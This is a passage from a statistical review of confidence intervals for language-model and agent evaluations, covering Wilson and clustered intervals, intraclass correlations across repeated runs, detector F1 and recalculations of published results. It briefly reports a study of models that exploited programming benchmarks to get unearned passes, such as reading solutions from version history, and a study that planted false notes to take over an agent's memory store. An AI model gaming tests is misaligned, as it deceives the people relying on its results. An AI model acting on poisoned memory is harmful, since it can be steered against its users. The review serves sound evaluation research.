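Bowyer and colleagues mainly criticize the Wald interval, which they call a CLT interval because it relies on the central limit theorem. When they drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, its coverage was only 92.5% even with 100 independent questions. They also show it failing on a real 20-question test of tool use, in which a model spells out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some models' Wald intervals extended past the possible range, and others had zero width. For independent questions, they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which had good coverage.

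Their criticism of clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for questions that share a passage, is more contentious. They simulated datasets in which each cluster has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. In small datasets, intervals based on clustered standard errors had too little coverage, as did intervals from methods that ignored clusters. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every dataset size.

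The experiment arguably tested a weak version of clustered standard errors. It used the normal quantile of 1.96 regardless of the number of clusters, and it omitted the usual variance correction for having few clusters. Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals with an effective sample size and reduced degrees of freedom come from survey statistics of the 1990s and had close to 95% coverage in Anglin's simulation, although Bowyer and colleagues say they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data. Bowyer and colleagues also report the total number of questions in each dataset but not the number of clusters, so it is hard to tell how severe the test was.

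The Bayesian model may have had an unfair advantage because, as with F1, the data came from its own prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further tests with other distributions of the overall rate and with fixed rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The Bayesian intervals stayed close to nominal coverage, while the other methods performed poorly on small datasets. This is good evidence that the assumed distribution of the overall rate does not matter much. In the fixed-rate tests, however, the strength of clustering still came from the distribution that the model assumes.

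That assumption is strong. In their model, the ICC is 1/(1 + d), where d measures how tightly the clusters' rates gather around the overall rate. They draw d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the average ICC is about 0.6 and the chance of an ICC below 0.2 is less than 2%. An ICC as low as Anglin's 0.11 would be rare under this model.

After a perfect score, the ICC that Bowyer and colleagues assumed determines the model's interval. For Detector B's recall, with five hits in each of six tasks, the model gives a lower limit of about 0.69. A Wilson interval would give the same limit for between eight and nine independent cases, which corresponds to an ICC of a little over 0.6. The model has a real advantage here because the clustered standard error is zero, so an interval based on it would have zero width whichever t quantile was used.

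Clustered standard errors are therefore easiest to defend for suites with dozens of clusters and a fair number of errors. Bowyer and colleagues accept that CLT methods usually work when their assumptions hold, but avoid naming a sample size at which the methods become safe. Their objection applies even to clustered standard errors when a detector makes few errors on few tasks.

### Few clusters, high scores and F1 together

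Across the studies, Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow when samples are small and scores are high. Using Wilson intervals or adding a few imaginary cases to the data largely solves this when the real cases are independent. Anglin and Bowyer et al. both find that ignoring strong clustering harms coverage much more than choosing the wrong formula for independent cases. But no study tests all the conditions of a small agent suite together.

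| Simulation | Score | True values | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | F1 | 0.32 and 0.8 | None |
| Anglin, independent texts | F1 | 0.50 to 0.95 | None |
| Anglin, nested texts | A proportion | 0.9 on average | 5 to 50 |
| Bowyer and colleagues, F1 | F1 | Mostly below 0.5 | None |
| Bowyer and colleagues, clustered | A proportion | 0 to 1 | Number not given |
| André and colleagues | Accuracy, F1 and others | Those of 19 real models on each task | None |

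An extreme version of the missing case can be calculated exactly. Suppose a detector labels the invented suite of six faulty and six clean tasks, and gets either all five runs of a task right or all five wrong. If it has a 7% chance of mislabeling each task, its true F1 is 0.93.

With twelve tasks, this detector gets a perfect score 42% of the time. The indirect Wilson interval for 60 independent cases then starts at 0.940, which is above the true F1. If the detector gets two or more tasks wrong, the interval ends below 0.93, which is below the true F1. The interval contains the true F1 only when the detector gets exactly one task wrong, so its coverage is 38%.

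Counting each task as a single case raises the coverage of the same Wilson method to about 96%. The method works even when F1 is high and there are only twelve clusters, provided the evaluator knows how strongly the runs agree.

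## How strongly outcomes cluster in real evaluations

Evaluators can measure an ICC on any benchmark with several cases per cluster, and a number of studies have done so or published enough data to calculate one. Nearly all of these studies measured how consistently agents or models succeed. The errors of a detector that reads the agents' traces may cluster more or less strongly than that.

### Questions that share a passage

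In 2024, Miller brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into language-model evaluation, where most published scores had no error bars. The Llama 3 report did include them, but it treated questions as independent, so Miller thought its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it was 1.10 times as large.

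Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. Miller does not report ICCs, but combining the design effects with average cluster sizes gives values of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The DROP value is rough because the simple formula assumes that every passage has the same number of questions. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, yet their ICCs differ by a factor of about five, so one benchmark's ICC is a poor estimate of another's, even when both are of the same type.

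### Repeated runs of the same task

Miller warned that pooling repeated answers to one question breaks the independence assumption in the same way. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how strongly such answers agree. They ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning and tool use, and on a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. They treated each question as a cluster and had a language model score each answer as right or wrong.

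On the full GAIA set, GPT-4o had ICCs of 0.561, 0.662 and 0.304 on the three difficulty levels, and GPT-5 had 0.774, 0.745 and 0.629. On FRAMES, the ICCs for eight model setups ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 0.712 for FRAMES, but its results table lists 0.735.

Mustahsan and colleagues describe a high ICC as good reliability, because an agent that always passes or always fails a given question is predictable. But the more predictable the agent is on each question, the less another run of the same question helps to narrow the confidence interval.

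When one outcome is rare, as a detector's errors are, runs can agree either weakly or strongly. The lowest ICC, 0.304, comes from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, where it answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly. But a Qwen model with 13.0% accuracy on a sample of 50 GAIA questions had an ICC of 0.736.

The paper's formula for the standard error of accuracy divides by the total number of trials, as if they were independent. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA level, which has 53 questions, the formula gives an interval of ±1.4 percentage points. The results table gives ±8.7 points, which matches an interval calculated from the 53 question averages. The same calculation reproduces all but one of the other GAIA intervals. Most of these intervals therefore allow for clustering, but an evaluator who copied the formula would get intervals about six times too narrow.

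How they calculate the ICC also matters for suites with few runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, their estimate falls from 0.648 with two trials per question to 0.561 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but most of it comes from their formula, which treats the variance of the observed question averages as the variance between questions. Those averages also include some random variation between runs. If the long-run ICC is 0.56, the formula should give about 0.64 with two trials.

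The ICC formula used for Detector A subtracts this leftover variation and gives an ICC of 0.50 for the detector's recall. The formula from Mustahsan and colleagues would give 0.55. With five runs per task and no clustering, their formula would still give about 0.17.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, tested agents on office work in simulated email, calendar, document and chat services. A program scored each run by comparing the services' databases before and after, so the scoring added no noise. In a pilot with 40 tasks and 30 runs per task, the ICC was 0.48. The pilot's reliability figures are consistent with this, implying ICCs between about 0.34 and 0.57 for the three outcomes scored, highest for task success.

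The main study ran each task five times. For the six models that ran on the same agent software with full instructions, the intervals for task success are 36 to 40 points wide, compared with about 19 points for 100 independent runs. The design effects are therefore between 3.5 and 4.5, close to the maximum of 5 for five runs, and the implied ICCs are between about 0.6 and 0.9. The pilot, which used a single, weaker model, had an ICC of 0.48. This would have understated the clustering in the main study, even though the benchmark was nearly the same.

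Programming problems give similar values. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, pooled intervals were too narrow by a factor of about two, which implies a design effect of 4 and an ICC of about 0.75.

Run-to-run variation can be larger when tasks are scored on a scale. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks and varied settings including the instructions, time limit and underlying model. Among genuine attempts, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. If each configuration is treated as a cluster, the ICC is roughly 0.46.

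### Many cases from one template

When dozens of cases come from one template, even a moderate ICC leads to a large design effect. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 engineer-written maintenance rules into multiple-choice questions, including 5,180 on choosing the right repair or inspection, about 44 per rule. With rules as clusters and correct answers as the outcome, they report a mean ICC of 0.896 over 30 models and a design effect of about 40. At 75% accuracy, the half-width of the interval grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the 5,180 questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones.

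Other figures in the same paper are inconsistent with an ICC this high. With an ICC of 0.896 and 75% accuracy, most rules would be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the accuracies of individual rules would have a standard deviation of about 0.41. The measured standard deviation averages 0.222, and only 7.3% of rule-model combinations have an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals from the rules' accuracies. These are 3.2 times as wide as intervals for independent questions, which implies a design effect of about 10. The measured standard deviation and the design effect both suggest an ICC of about 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500.

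One possible explanation is that 0.896 measures the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions rather than the correlation between two single questions. With 44 questions per rule, a correlation of 0.16 between single questions would make the average's reliability about 0.9. Statisticians call both quantities intraclass correlations (ICCs), but the design-effect formula requires the correlation between single questions, so it is important to check which one a published ICC is before using it.

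Identical prompts are an extreme kind of template. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) examined language models that answer surveys as simulated people. Each person had only four demographic attributes, so the 500 respondents had only between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, and the model gave nearly the same answer each time it saw the same prompt. Resampling prompts instead of respondents made the median interval 2.27 times as wide. If the respondents were spread evenly over 118 prompts and each prompt always produced the same answer, the interval would be about 2.06 times as wide. The measured factor is higher, presumably because some prompts had many more respondents than others.

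Answers to the same prompt agree less when they come from different models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times, and the outcome was whether an answer named particular individuals. The ICC within a prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect is 5.90, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Clustering can matter even when the ICC is almost zero if the clusters are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and treated each subject as a cluster. For one pair of models, the per-question score difference had an ICC of only 0.0002, but the design effect was still 1.19 because each subject has about 860 questions. Resampling the 14 subjects gave design effects from 1.00 to 1.64. A low ICC therefore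 doesn't justify ignoring clustering by agent system or fault type if each group has hundreds of cases.

### Scores and differences between scores

Clustering in a score does not always carry over to the difference between two scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that answer from a store of notes and write their answers back into it. They planted false notes and recorded whether these took over the store. They ran five models from each of 44 random seeds, for a total of 220 runs. Runs with the same seed agreed strongly, so the design effect for pooled rates was about 3.6, which implies an ICC of about 0.65.

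When Chen and colleagues compared conditions within the same seed, the design effect was only 1.14 to 1.47, because seed effects shared by both conditions cancel out. For the same reason, *Who Gets Named* warns against applying its design effect to comparisons between models, since every model answered every prompt. But pairing may remove only part of the clustering. For the two best models in De Silva and colleagues' benchmark, the test statistic for the difference was 1.43 with questions as the unit of analysis and 0.66 with rules.

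The seeds also show that an ICC estimated from a few clusters can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues estimated that the seed accounted for 2.0% of the variance with three seeds and 68.8% with nine, so an evaluator who stopped at three would have concluded that clustering was negligible.

Another experiment had ten trials on each of 36 real facts. The ICC within a fact was 0.077 and the design effect was 1.69. Although this clustering was weak, the choice of method changed the conclusion, because an interval from a rule of thumb included zero and one from a cluster bootstrap did not. A single design effect summarizes clustering in one outcome, so it may not suit every quantity calculated from the same runs. A cluster bootstrap recalculates the quantity itself, but with 36 clusters it also has some error.

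The following table lists these measurements. The last column gives the design effect each ICC would produce with five cases per cluster, as in the invented suite.

| Study | What was scored | Cluster and cases in each | ICC | Design effect | With five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, DROP | Answers | Passage, about 16 | about 0.54 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Miller, MGSM | Answers | Problem, 10 | about 0.28 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
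| Miller, RACE-H | Answers | Passage, about 3 | about 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Agents' answers | Question, 64 | 0.30 to 0.77 | 20 to 50 | 2.2 to 4.1 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Agents' answers | Question, 64 | 0.50 to 0.74 | 32 to 47 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| Li and colleagues, pilot | Agents' runs | Task, 30 | 0.48 | 15 | 2.9 |
| De Silva and colleagues, as published | Answers | Rule, about 44 | 0.90 | 40 | 4.6 |
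| De Silva and colleagues, from the rules' spread | Answers | Rule, about 44 | about 0.2 | about 10 | 1.8 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Naming of individuals | Prompt, 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, seeds | Takeover of the store | Seed, 5 | about 0.65 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, facts | Runs on real facts | Fact, 10 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

### Agent success and detector error

If a detector's misses clustered as strongly as the GAIA answers do, 30 faulty cases from six tasks would provide as much information as 7 to 14 independent ones. But the GAIA figures describe how consistently an agent solves the same question across runs. Estimating this for a detector suite requires the probability that a detector that misses a fault in one run also misses it in another run of the same task.

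In the invented suite, the agent's outcomes and Detector A's misses have different ICCs. Faults are assigned by task, so a task's five runs are either all faulty or all clean, and the ICC of the agent's outcomes is 1. Detector A's three misses all fall in one task, and their ICC is 0.5. If they had fallen in three different tasks, the estimate would have been −0.09, but the ICC of the agent's outcomes would still have been 1. The ICC of the agent's outcomes therefore can't be used to determine whether the detector's misses cluster.

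Conversely, a detector's misses can cluster strongly by task even when the agent's failures do not. Suppose an agent fails about half the time on every task, so its outcomes have an ICC of zero. If one task uses a tool whose log the detector cannot read, the detector will miss every failure on that task.

What matters is how unevenly the detector's errors are spread over tasks. If q is the miss rate on a task and q̄ is its average over tasks, the ICC of the misses is:

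ρ = variance of q between tasks / (q̄(1 − q̄))

Two detectors can both miss 2% of faults and have very different ICCs. A detector that misses 40% of the faults in one task out of 20 and none elsewhere has an ICC of 0.39, while one whose miss rates are spread evenly between 0% and 4% across tasks has an ICC below 0.01. With five runs per task, their design effects are 2.6 and 1.03. When misses are confined to a small share of tasks, the ICC is roughly the miss rate on those tasks. A detector that misses every fault in one task and almost none elsewhere therefore has an ICC near 1, even if its overall recall is high.

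The ICC for detector errors also has to be estimated separately for faulty and clean cases. Detector B flags every run of the six faulty tasks and no run of the six clean ones, so its flags have an ICC of 1 across the whole suite even though it makes no errors. An ICC computed on both groups together measures the difference between faulty and clean tasks, which the detector is supposed to pick up.

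### Repeated verdicts on the same item

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) comes closest to measuring a detector's errors. Zhang and Martinez asked seven openly available language models whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Each model judged 150 items from a balanced benchmark and 100 from a harder one, ten times per item, under three versions of the prompt, one of which omitted the reference answer.

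Zhang and Martinez calculated ICCs separately for correct and incorrect answers, so their figures measure how errors cluster. On the balanced benchmark, the ICCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts on an item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The median design effect across all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark corresponds to an ICC of about 0.7. At that level, treating ten verdicts on an item as independent makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

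More capable judges did not reliably have lower ICCs. With the benchmark's standard prompt, the judge with the lowest error rates, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, had an ICC of 0.88. That ICC is imprecise because the judge was wrong on only about 5% of verdicts, equivalent to roughly seven items. Adjusting for the models' ratings of each item's difficulty removed at most 35% of the extra variance between items.

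Strong agreement between repeated verdicts can also bias an estimated error rate. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that treats the ten verdicts as independent and estimates a judge's error rates without human labels. The model underestimated the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31. Such a model cannot distinguish ten identical wrong verdicts from ten correct ones, so repeating the same question to a detector does not replace labelled cases.

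These ICCs do not transfer directly to a suite with several runs per task, because the ten verdicts concern exactly the same text, while two runs of one task produce different traces. Zhang and Martinez used at most one answer per question to keep their items independent, so their data contain no information about errors on different answers to the same question.

For the same detector and the same population of traces, the ICC for single verdicts on two traces of the same task cannot exceed the ICC for repeated verdicts on one trace. The numerator of the ICC for repeated verdicts is the variance of the error rate across all traces, and the numerator of the same-task ICC is only the part of that variance that lies between tasks. An evaluator could therefore run a detector several times on each trace to get an upper limit on how strongly its errors cluster by task. This limit is useless for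 a fixed rule, which always gives the same verdict on the same trace and so has an ICC of 1 for repeated verdicts.

None of these studies measured the ICC of a detector's errors across different runs of the same task, though such a measurement may exist elsewhere. The ICC of 0.11 in Anglin's simulation of nested texts was assumed, not measured. The ICCs for agents' success and for repeated verdicts can suggest a range to assume for a detector's errors, but not where in that range a particular detector lies.

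Existing suites could provide the missing measurement. A detector that mislabelled 5% of the traces in MAADBench would make 260 errors, enough to see whether they fall mostly on a few tasks. The calculation requires only each trace's task, true label and detector verdict.

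## Published results read again with the clusters counted

Few papers report a detector's verdict on every case along with the task each case came from, but many report enough counts to recalculate an interval with whole clusters as the unit. Some authors have already done so.

### False alarms by run, value and datasheet

Ye and Lin give three different bounds for their silent-failure detector, which flagged none of 207 clean cases. They asked three models to look up 25 datasheet values, three times each, and kept the runs that returned the correct value as clean cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 supplied 75 cases each, and Qwen3.6-27B supplied 57. Qwen missed one value all three times, so the 207 cases come from 74 of the 75 combinations of value and model.

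If all 207 cases were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 1.4%. Ye and Lin point out that the cases are not independent, and also give bounds of 4.0% for the 74 combinations and about 11% for the 25 values. The exact binomial formula reproduces all three bounds. The table adds a recalculated row for datasheets and a recalculated column for F1. The F1 values are calculated assuming perfect recall and the suite's mix of 50 planted faults and 207 clean cases.

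| Unit | Number without a false alarm | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | Lower bound on F1 (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 207 | 1.4% | 0.97 |
| Value and model | 74 | 4.0% | 0.92 |
| Value | 25 | 11% | 0.81 |
| Datasheet (recalculated) | 3 | 63% | 0.43 |

The bound for the 25 values does not require an ICC. If each value has about the same number of runs, the chance that at least one of a value's runs triggers a false alarm is no lower than the average false-alarm rate per run. An upper bound on that chance is therefore also an upper bound on the per-run rate, however strongly a value's runs are correlated. The bound is too cautious if the runs are nearly independent.

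The last row matters for using the detector on other datasheets. On a simple datasheet, an agent might find every value by reading one section, without searching the text or extracting a table, and the detector would flag every such run. Three datasheets are too few to show how often this happens.

Counting the 25 values as 25 relevant cases would give a lower bound of 0.94 for F1. This is too high because each value has two planted faults but about eight clean runs, so a single value that always triggers false alarms adds about eight false positives. The number of faulty clusters is not enough to bound F1 when those clusters contain many more clean cases than faulty ones.

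The detector caught all 50 faults, which gives a one-sided lower bound on recall of 0.94 if the faults are independent and 0.89 if each distinct value counts once. Neither bound is informative, because the experiment's construction guarantees perfect recall. The repeat experiments on GPT-5.1 and Qwen, where the detector caught 32 of 32 and 21 of 21 faults, are uninformative about recall for the same reason.

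The tool logs contain more information about false alarms than the zero count does. Clean runs used text search or table extraction five times on average, and only six of the 207 cleared the rule requiring these tools by a single call. Unlike the flags, the number of calls varies between runs, so its ICC can be estimated. This ICC would show whether the runs closest to a false alarm tend to share a value, though it would not be the ICC of false alarms.

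In live use, the detector raised no flags on the 14 jobs where it could have fired. Ye and Lin calculate an upper bound of 19% on the flag rate and warn that this is too low because the jobs reuse documents and configurations. They do not say how many distinct documents there were, so we cannot correct the bound.

They also tested a second instrument, a set of rules that labels the causes of failed runs, against the judgments of a person who had not seen its output. Of the 27 runs the person could judge, the rules and the person both called 21 clean and three problematic, and the rules missed three other problematic runs. Agreement is 89%, but F1 on these counts is only 0.67. The recalculated Wilson interval, using the indirect method on six relevant cases, is 0.32 to 0.90. Some of the runs may concern the same datasheet value, which could widen the interval.

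Programs that generate test cases can produce a very low upper limit on the false-alarm rate. No false alarms in 10,000 cases gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.000384, but whether that limit is meaningful depends on how the cases were generated. If a program filled in 100 templates 100 times each, and the detector always treated variants of a template alike, the result would count as 0 of 100 and the upper limit would be 0.037. Similarly, zero events in 141 trials from nine clusters give an upper limit of 0.0265 when trials are counted and 0.299 when clusters are counted.

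### A suite where flagging everything scores 0.952

A detector that flags every case has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of cases that are faulty, π. Its F1 is therefore:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

The runtime-fault suite of Zhang and colleagues has 25 traces for each of ten fault types and 25 clean traces, so a detector that flags every trace gets an F1 of 500/525, or 0.952. The indirect Wilson interval for that score is narrow, from 0.930 to 0.968, even though the detector cannot distinguish faulty traces from clean ones. A detector that raises no false alarms would have to find at least 228 of the 250 faults to score higher.

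Zhang and colleagues do not report F1. They report how often a detector ranks the correct fault type first or in its top three, how often it locates the faulty component, and, separately, its results on clean traces. Separate figures are useful because F1 can hide a detector's weaknesses. Their smallest detector, Qwen3-1.7B, recognized only one clean trace as clean and ranked the correct fault first in 15.6% of faulty traces, but its F1 for detecting whether a fault is present would be 0.954 if it called all the faulty traces faulty.

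They do not report intervals either, but we can calculate some from their counts. Qwen3-14B recognized 24 of the 25 clean traces as clean, so its false-alarm rate is 4%, with a recalculated Wilson interval of 0.7% to 19.5%. Each clean trace has its own input, so repeated inputs are not a problem. However, the traces come from only five systems, and we cannot adjust the interval for clustering by system without a breakdown of the results by system.

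The published results by fault type are enough to calculate a clustered interval for the faulty traces. The strongest detector, DeepSeek-v4-pro, had the correct fault in its top three for 85 of the 250 traces, or 34%. It did so for 24 of 25 traces when a tool returned an error and 23 of 25 when a call to another agent timed out, but for none of 25 when an oversized response flooded the model's context. The ICC within fault types is about 0.49.

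| Treatment of the ten fault types | Standard error | 95% interval (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, all traces independent | 3.0 points | 28% to 40% |
| Fixed, as strata | 2.2 points | 30% to 38% |
| A sample of possible fault types, as clusters | 11.0 points | 15% to 60% |

The last row includes the Dean-Pagano correction for having only ten clusters. No row accounts for the reuse of each input across all ten fault types, because the published tables don't break results down by input.

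In a second run on the same traces, DeepSeek's first choice changed on 48% of them, but its overall accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Its score on a fixed set of traces is therefore also an estimate, though apparently a fairly stable one.

### Counting each file or task once

In *Notes2Skills*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that uses a researcher's laboratory notes to decide whether to keep an instrument recording, flag it for review, cut it short, exclude it or change a detection threshold. They called the agent five times on each recording and compared the majority decision with a label that experts had agreed on.

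In one laboratory session, the agent was right on all 22 files. Liu and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 85.1% to 100%, based on files. The five calls on each file always agreed, so counting calls instead of files would have given 110 out of 110 and a lower limit of 96.6%. The extra calls show the agent is consistent, but they do not test it on new files. Two simpler versions of the system were just as consistent on this session but agreed with the experts little better than chance.

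All 22 files come from a single session, so the interval applies to further files of the same kind. The agent got 15 of 17 files right in a second session and 7 of 9 in a third. Pooling the 48 files as if they were independent would give a Wilson interval of 80% to 97%. Recalculating with sessions as clusters and the Dean-Pagano correction gives 46% to 99%. Liu and colleagues do not pool the files, and say that three sessions cannot show how well the system would work in other laboratories.

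The perfect score also depended on instructions that people had checked. When a language model extracted the instructions from the notes instead, accuracy on the same 22 files fell to 68%, below the interval's lower limit of 85.1%. The interval accounts for chance in the selection of files but not for a change in the system's inputs.

In this session, one version of the system flagged all 22 files for review. The published recall percentages imply that 20 of them needed it, so this version's F1 is 40/42, or 0.952. Flagging everything gives the same F1 on the runtime-fault suite because both have ten positive cases for every negative one. Liu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0 for this version, which means that agreement was no better than chance would produce.

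Luo and colleagues also avoid counting repeated attempts as separate evidence. In their comparison of models, they count each task once, as a violation if any passing attempt deliberately exploited the benchmark and as a non-violation otherwise. For GPT-6 Astra on SWEBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they found no violations in 96 tasks and give a Wilson upper limit of 3.85%.

This rule favours models with fewer attempts, as Luo and colleagues warn. On another programming benchmark, SWE Atlas TW, they found violations in 5 of 50 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 1 of 50 for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5 had three attempts per task and Fable 5.1 had one. If a task's attempts were independent and all passed, a rate of 10% over three attempts would correspond to 3.5% for one, so most of the fall from 10% to 2% could come from the number of attempts. If a task's attempts always had the same result,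 the extra attempts would make no difference.

Counting each task once does not make the tasks independent. Many of the violations on SWEBench Pro involved reading the solution from a project's version history, and tasks from the same project may share that weakness. Luo and colleagues do not say how many projects the 96 tasks came from, so we cannot calculate an interval clustered by project. More seriously, access to version history and the internet could differ between the models' evaluations. If access was blocked throughout Astra's evaluation, that one setting could explain many of the 96 clean results. Luo and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall in violations to better-behaved models.

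The hand-checked sample behind their chain of judges is very unbalanced. The two authors who labelled it agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 of the 39 runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, and all their disagreements went in the same direction. Only two splits of the 34 agreements fit these figures, either 33 unearned and one legitimate, or the reverse. The reverse is impossible because the two also disagreed about the kind of unearned pass in three runs that both had labelled unearned.

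The 31 runs on which both people and the judges agreed completely are therefore 30 unearned passes and one legitimate pass. Flagging every run in this sample would give an F1 of 60/61, or 0.984. The judges' F1 is 1, but its Wilson lower limit is 0.940, which is below 0.984, so we cannot conclude from this sample that the judges do better than flagging everything.

The judges found unearned passes in only about 9% of the passed tasks in the full study, so they do not flag everything. The hand-checked runs presumably came mostly from those the judges had flagged. If so, the perfect agreement is good evidence of the judges' precision but very little evidence of how many unearned passes they miss.

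### Five runs of the same 50 tasks

Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, had a GPT-5 agent enter hotel receipts into accounting software, item by item. A task counted as complete only if the items added up exactly to the total. They compared three versions of the agent, which kept the full history of tool calls, only the last five calls, or the last five calls plus a summary of earlier ones. Each version attempted the same 50 tasks five times.

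Lodha and colleagues compute two intervals for the completion rate. The first is a t interval with four degrees of freedom, which treats each run of the 50 tasks as one observation. The second is a Wilson interval that pools all 250 attempts. The table adds a Wilson interval that counts each task once, as if all five attempts at it had the same result.

| History kept | Mean and standard deviation over runs | t interval, 5 runs (recalculated) | Wilson, 250 attempts (published) | Wilson, 50 tasks (recalculated) |
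|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.0% ± 4.4 | 65.5% to 76.5% | 65.1% to 76.3% | 57.3% to 81.7% |
| Last five calls | 79.0% ± 8.2 | 68.8% to 89.2% | 73.5% to 83.6% | 65.9% to 88.0% |
| Last five calls and summary | 91.6% ± 1.7 | 89.5% to 93.7% | 87.5% to 94.4% | 80.7% to 96.6% |

The t interval does not account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. All five runs use the same 50 receipts, so their scores differ only because of run-to-run variation. The t interval is the right kind of interval for predicting another run of this benchmark, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

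The pooled Wilson interval does not account for agreement between attempts at the same task. If all 250 attempts were independent, the best agent's run scores would have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The observed value is 1.7, which suggests that mostly the same tasks fail in every run. If runs differ only by chance within tasks, the squared ratio of the observed to the expected standard deviation is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the ICC, so the ICC is about 0.81. Two smaller sets of travel, meal and gift receipts imply ICCs of 0.77 and 0.83 for the same agent.

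With an ICC of 0.8, the 250 attempts carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. This makes the best agent's interval for new receipts 82% to 96%, about twice as wide as the pooled interval. But the pooled interval is too wide for another run of the same receipts.

The pooled interval also leaves out anything that affects a whole run, such as a slow server. The agent that kept only the last five calls had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, against the 5.8 expected from independent attempts. Such effects may explain the difference, but five runs are too few to rule out chance. The t interval includes these effects, which is why it is wider than the pooled interval for this agent and narrower for the best one.

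Lodha and colleagues conclude from the pooled intervals for the two agents with shortened histories, which do not overlap, that the summary helps. That conclusion still holds for the same 50 tasks. Recalculating the interval for the difference from the run means, allowing for unequal variances, gives about 2.5 to 22.7 points. The same calculation for shortening the history without a summary gives −2.1 to 18.1 points, which includes zero, so that improvement is less certain.

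The intervals for new receipts in the last column overlap, so they do not settle the comparison. Because all the agents attempted the same tasks, a paired analysis could still show a clear difference. That analysis would need each task's results for every agent, and Lodha and colleagues chose not to rely on a paired test.

Reporting whole counts would also have exposed a small inconsistency. Completion rates of 71.0% and 79.0% over 250 attempts equal 177.5 and 197.5 completed tasks, but the paper's table of failures implies 177 and 197. The difference hardly affects these intervals, though near a perfect score a single error can move a confidence limit by several points.

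## How to report a perfect or near-perfect score

Most papers that introduce language-model benchmarks give no measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers often disagreed about how to code a paper. On the 46 papers they coded twice, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52.

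The review also included a small detector evaluation. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen 2,189 candidate papers and report an F1 of 84% against human labels on a sample of 50. Even if all 50 papers counted toward F1, the Wilson interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.91. It would be wider if the sample included true negatives, which don't count toward F1.

A confidence interval for performance on new items assumes that the test items were drawn at random, but only 7.0% of the reviewed papers relied entirely on random sampling to choose theirs.

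### Benchmarks at the ceiling

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. They use the word for a loss of contrast between models: a benchmark is saturated when its leading models score near the ceiling and the differences between them are within statistical error. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

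R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small relative to its standard error. It was at least 0.7 for the 29 benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

This formula uses the Wald standard error, which is zero when both scores are perfect, so R becomes 0/0. Akhtar and colleagues then add a small constant to the denominator, which makes R zero and the index 1, correctly indicating that the scores are equal. But the constant only prevents division by zero, and provides no information about how far apart the models' true accuracies could be.

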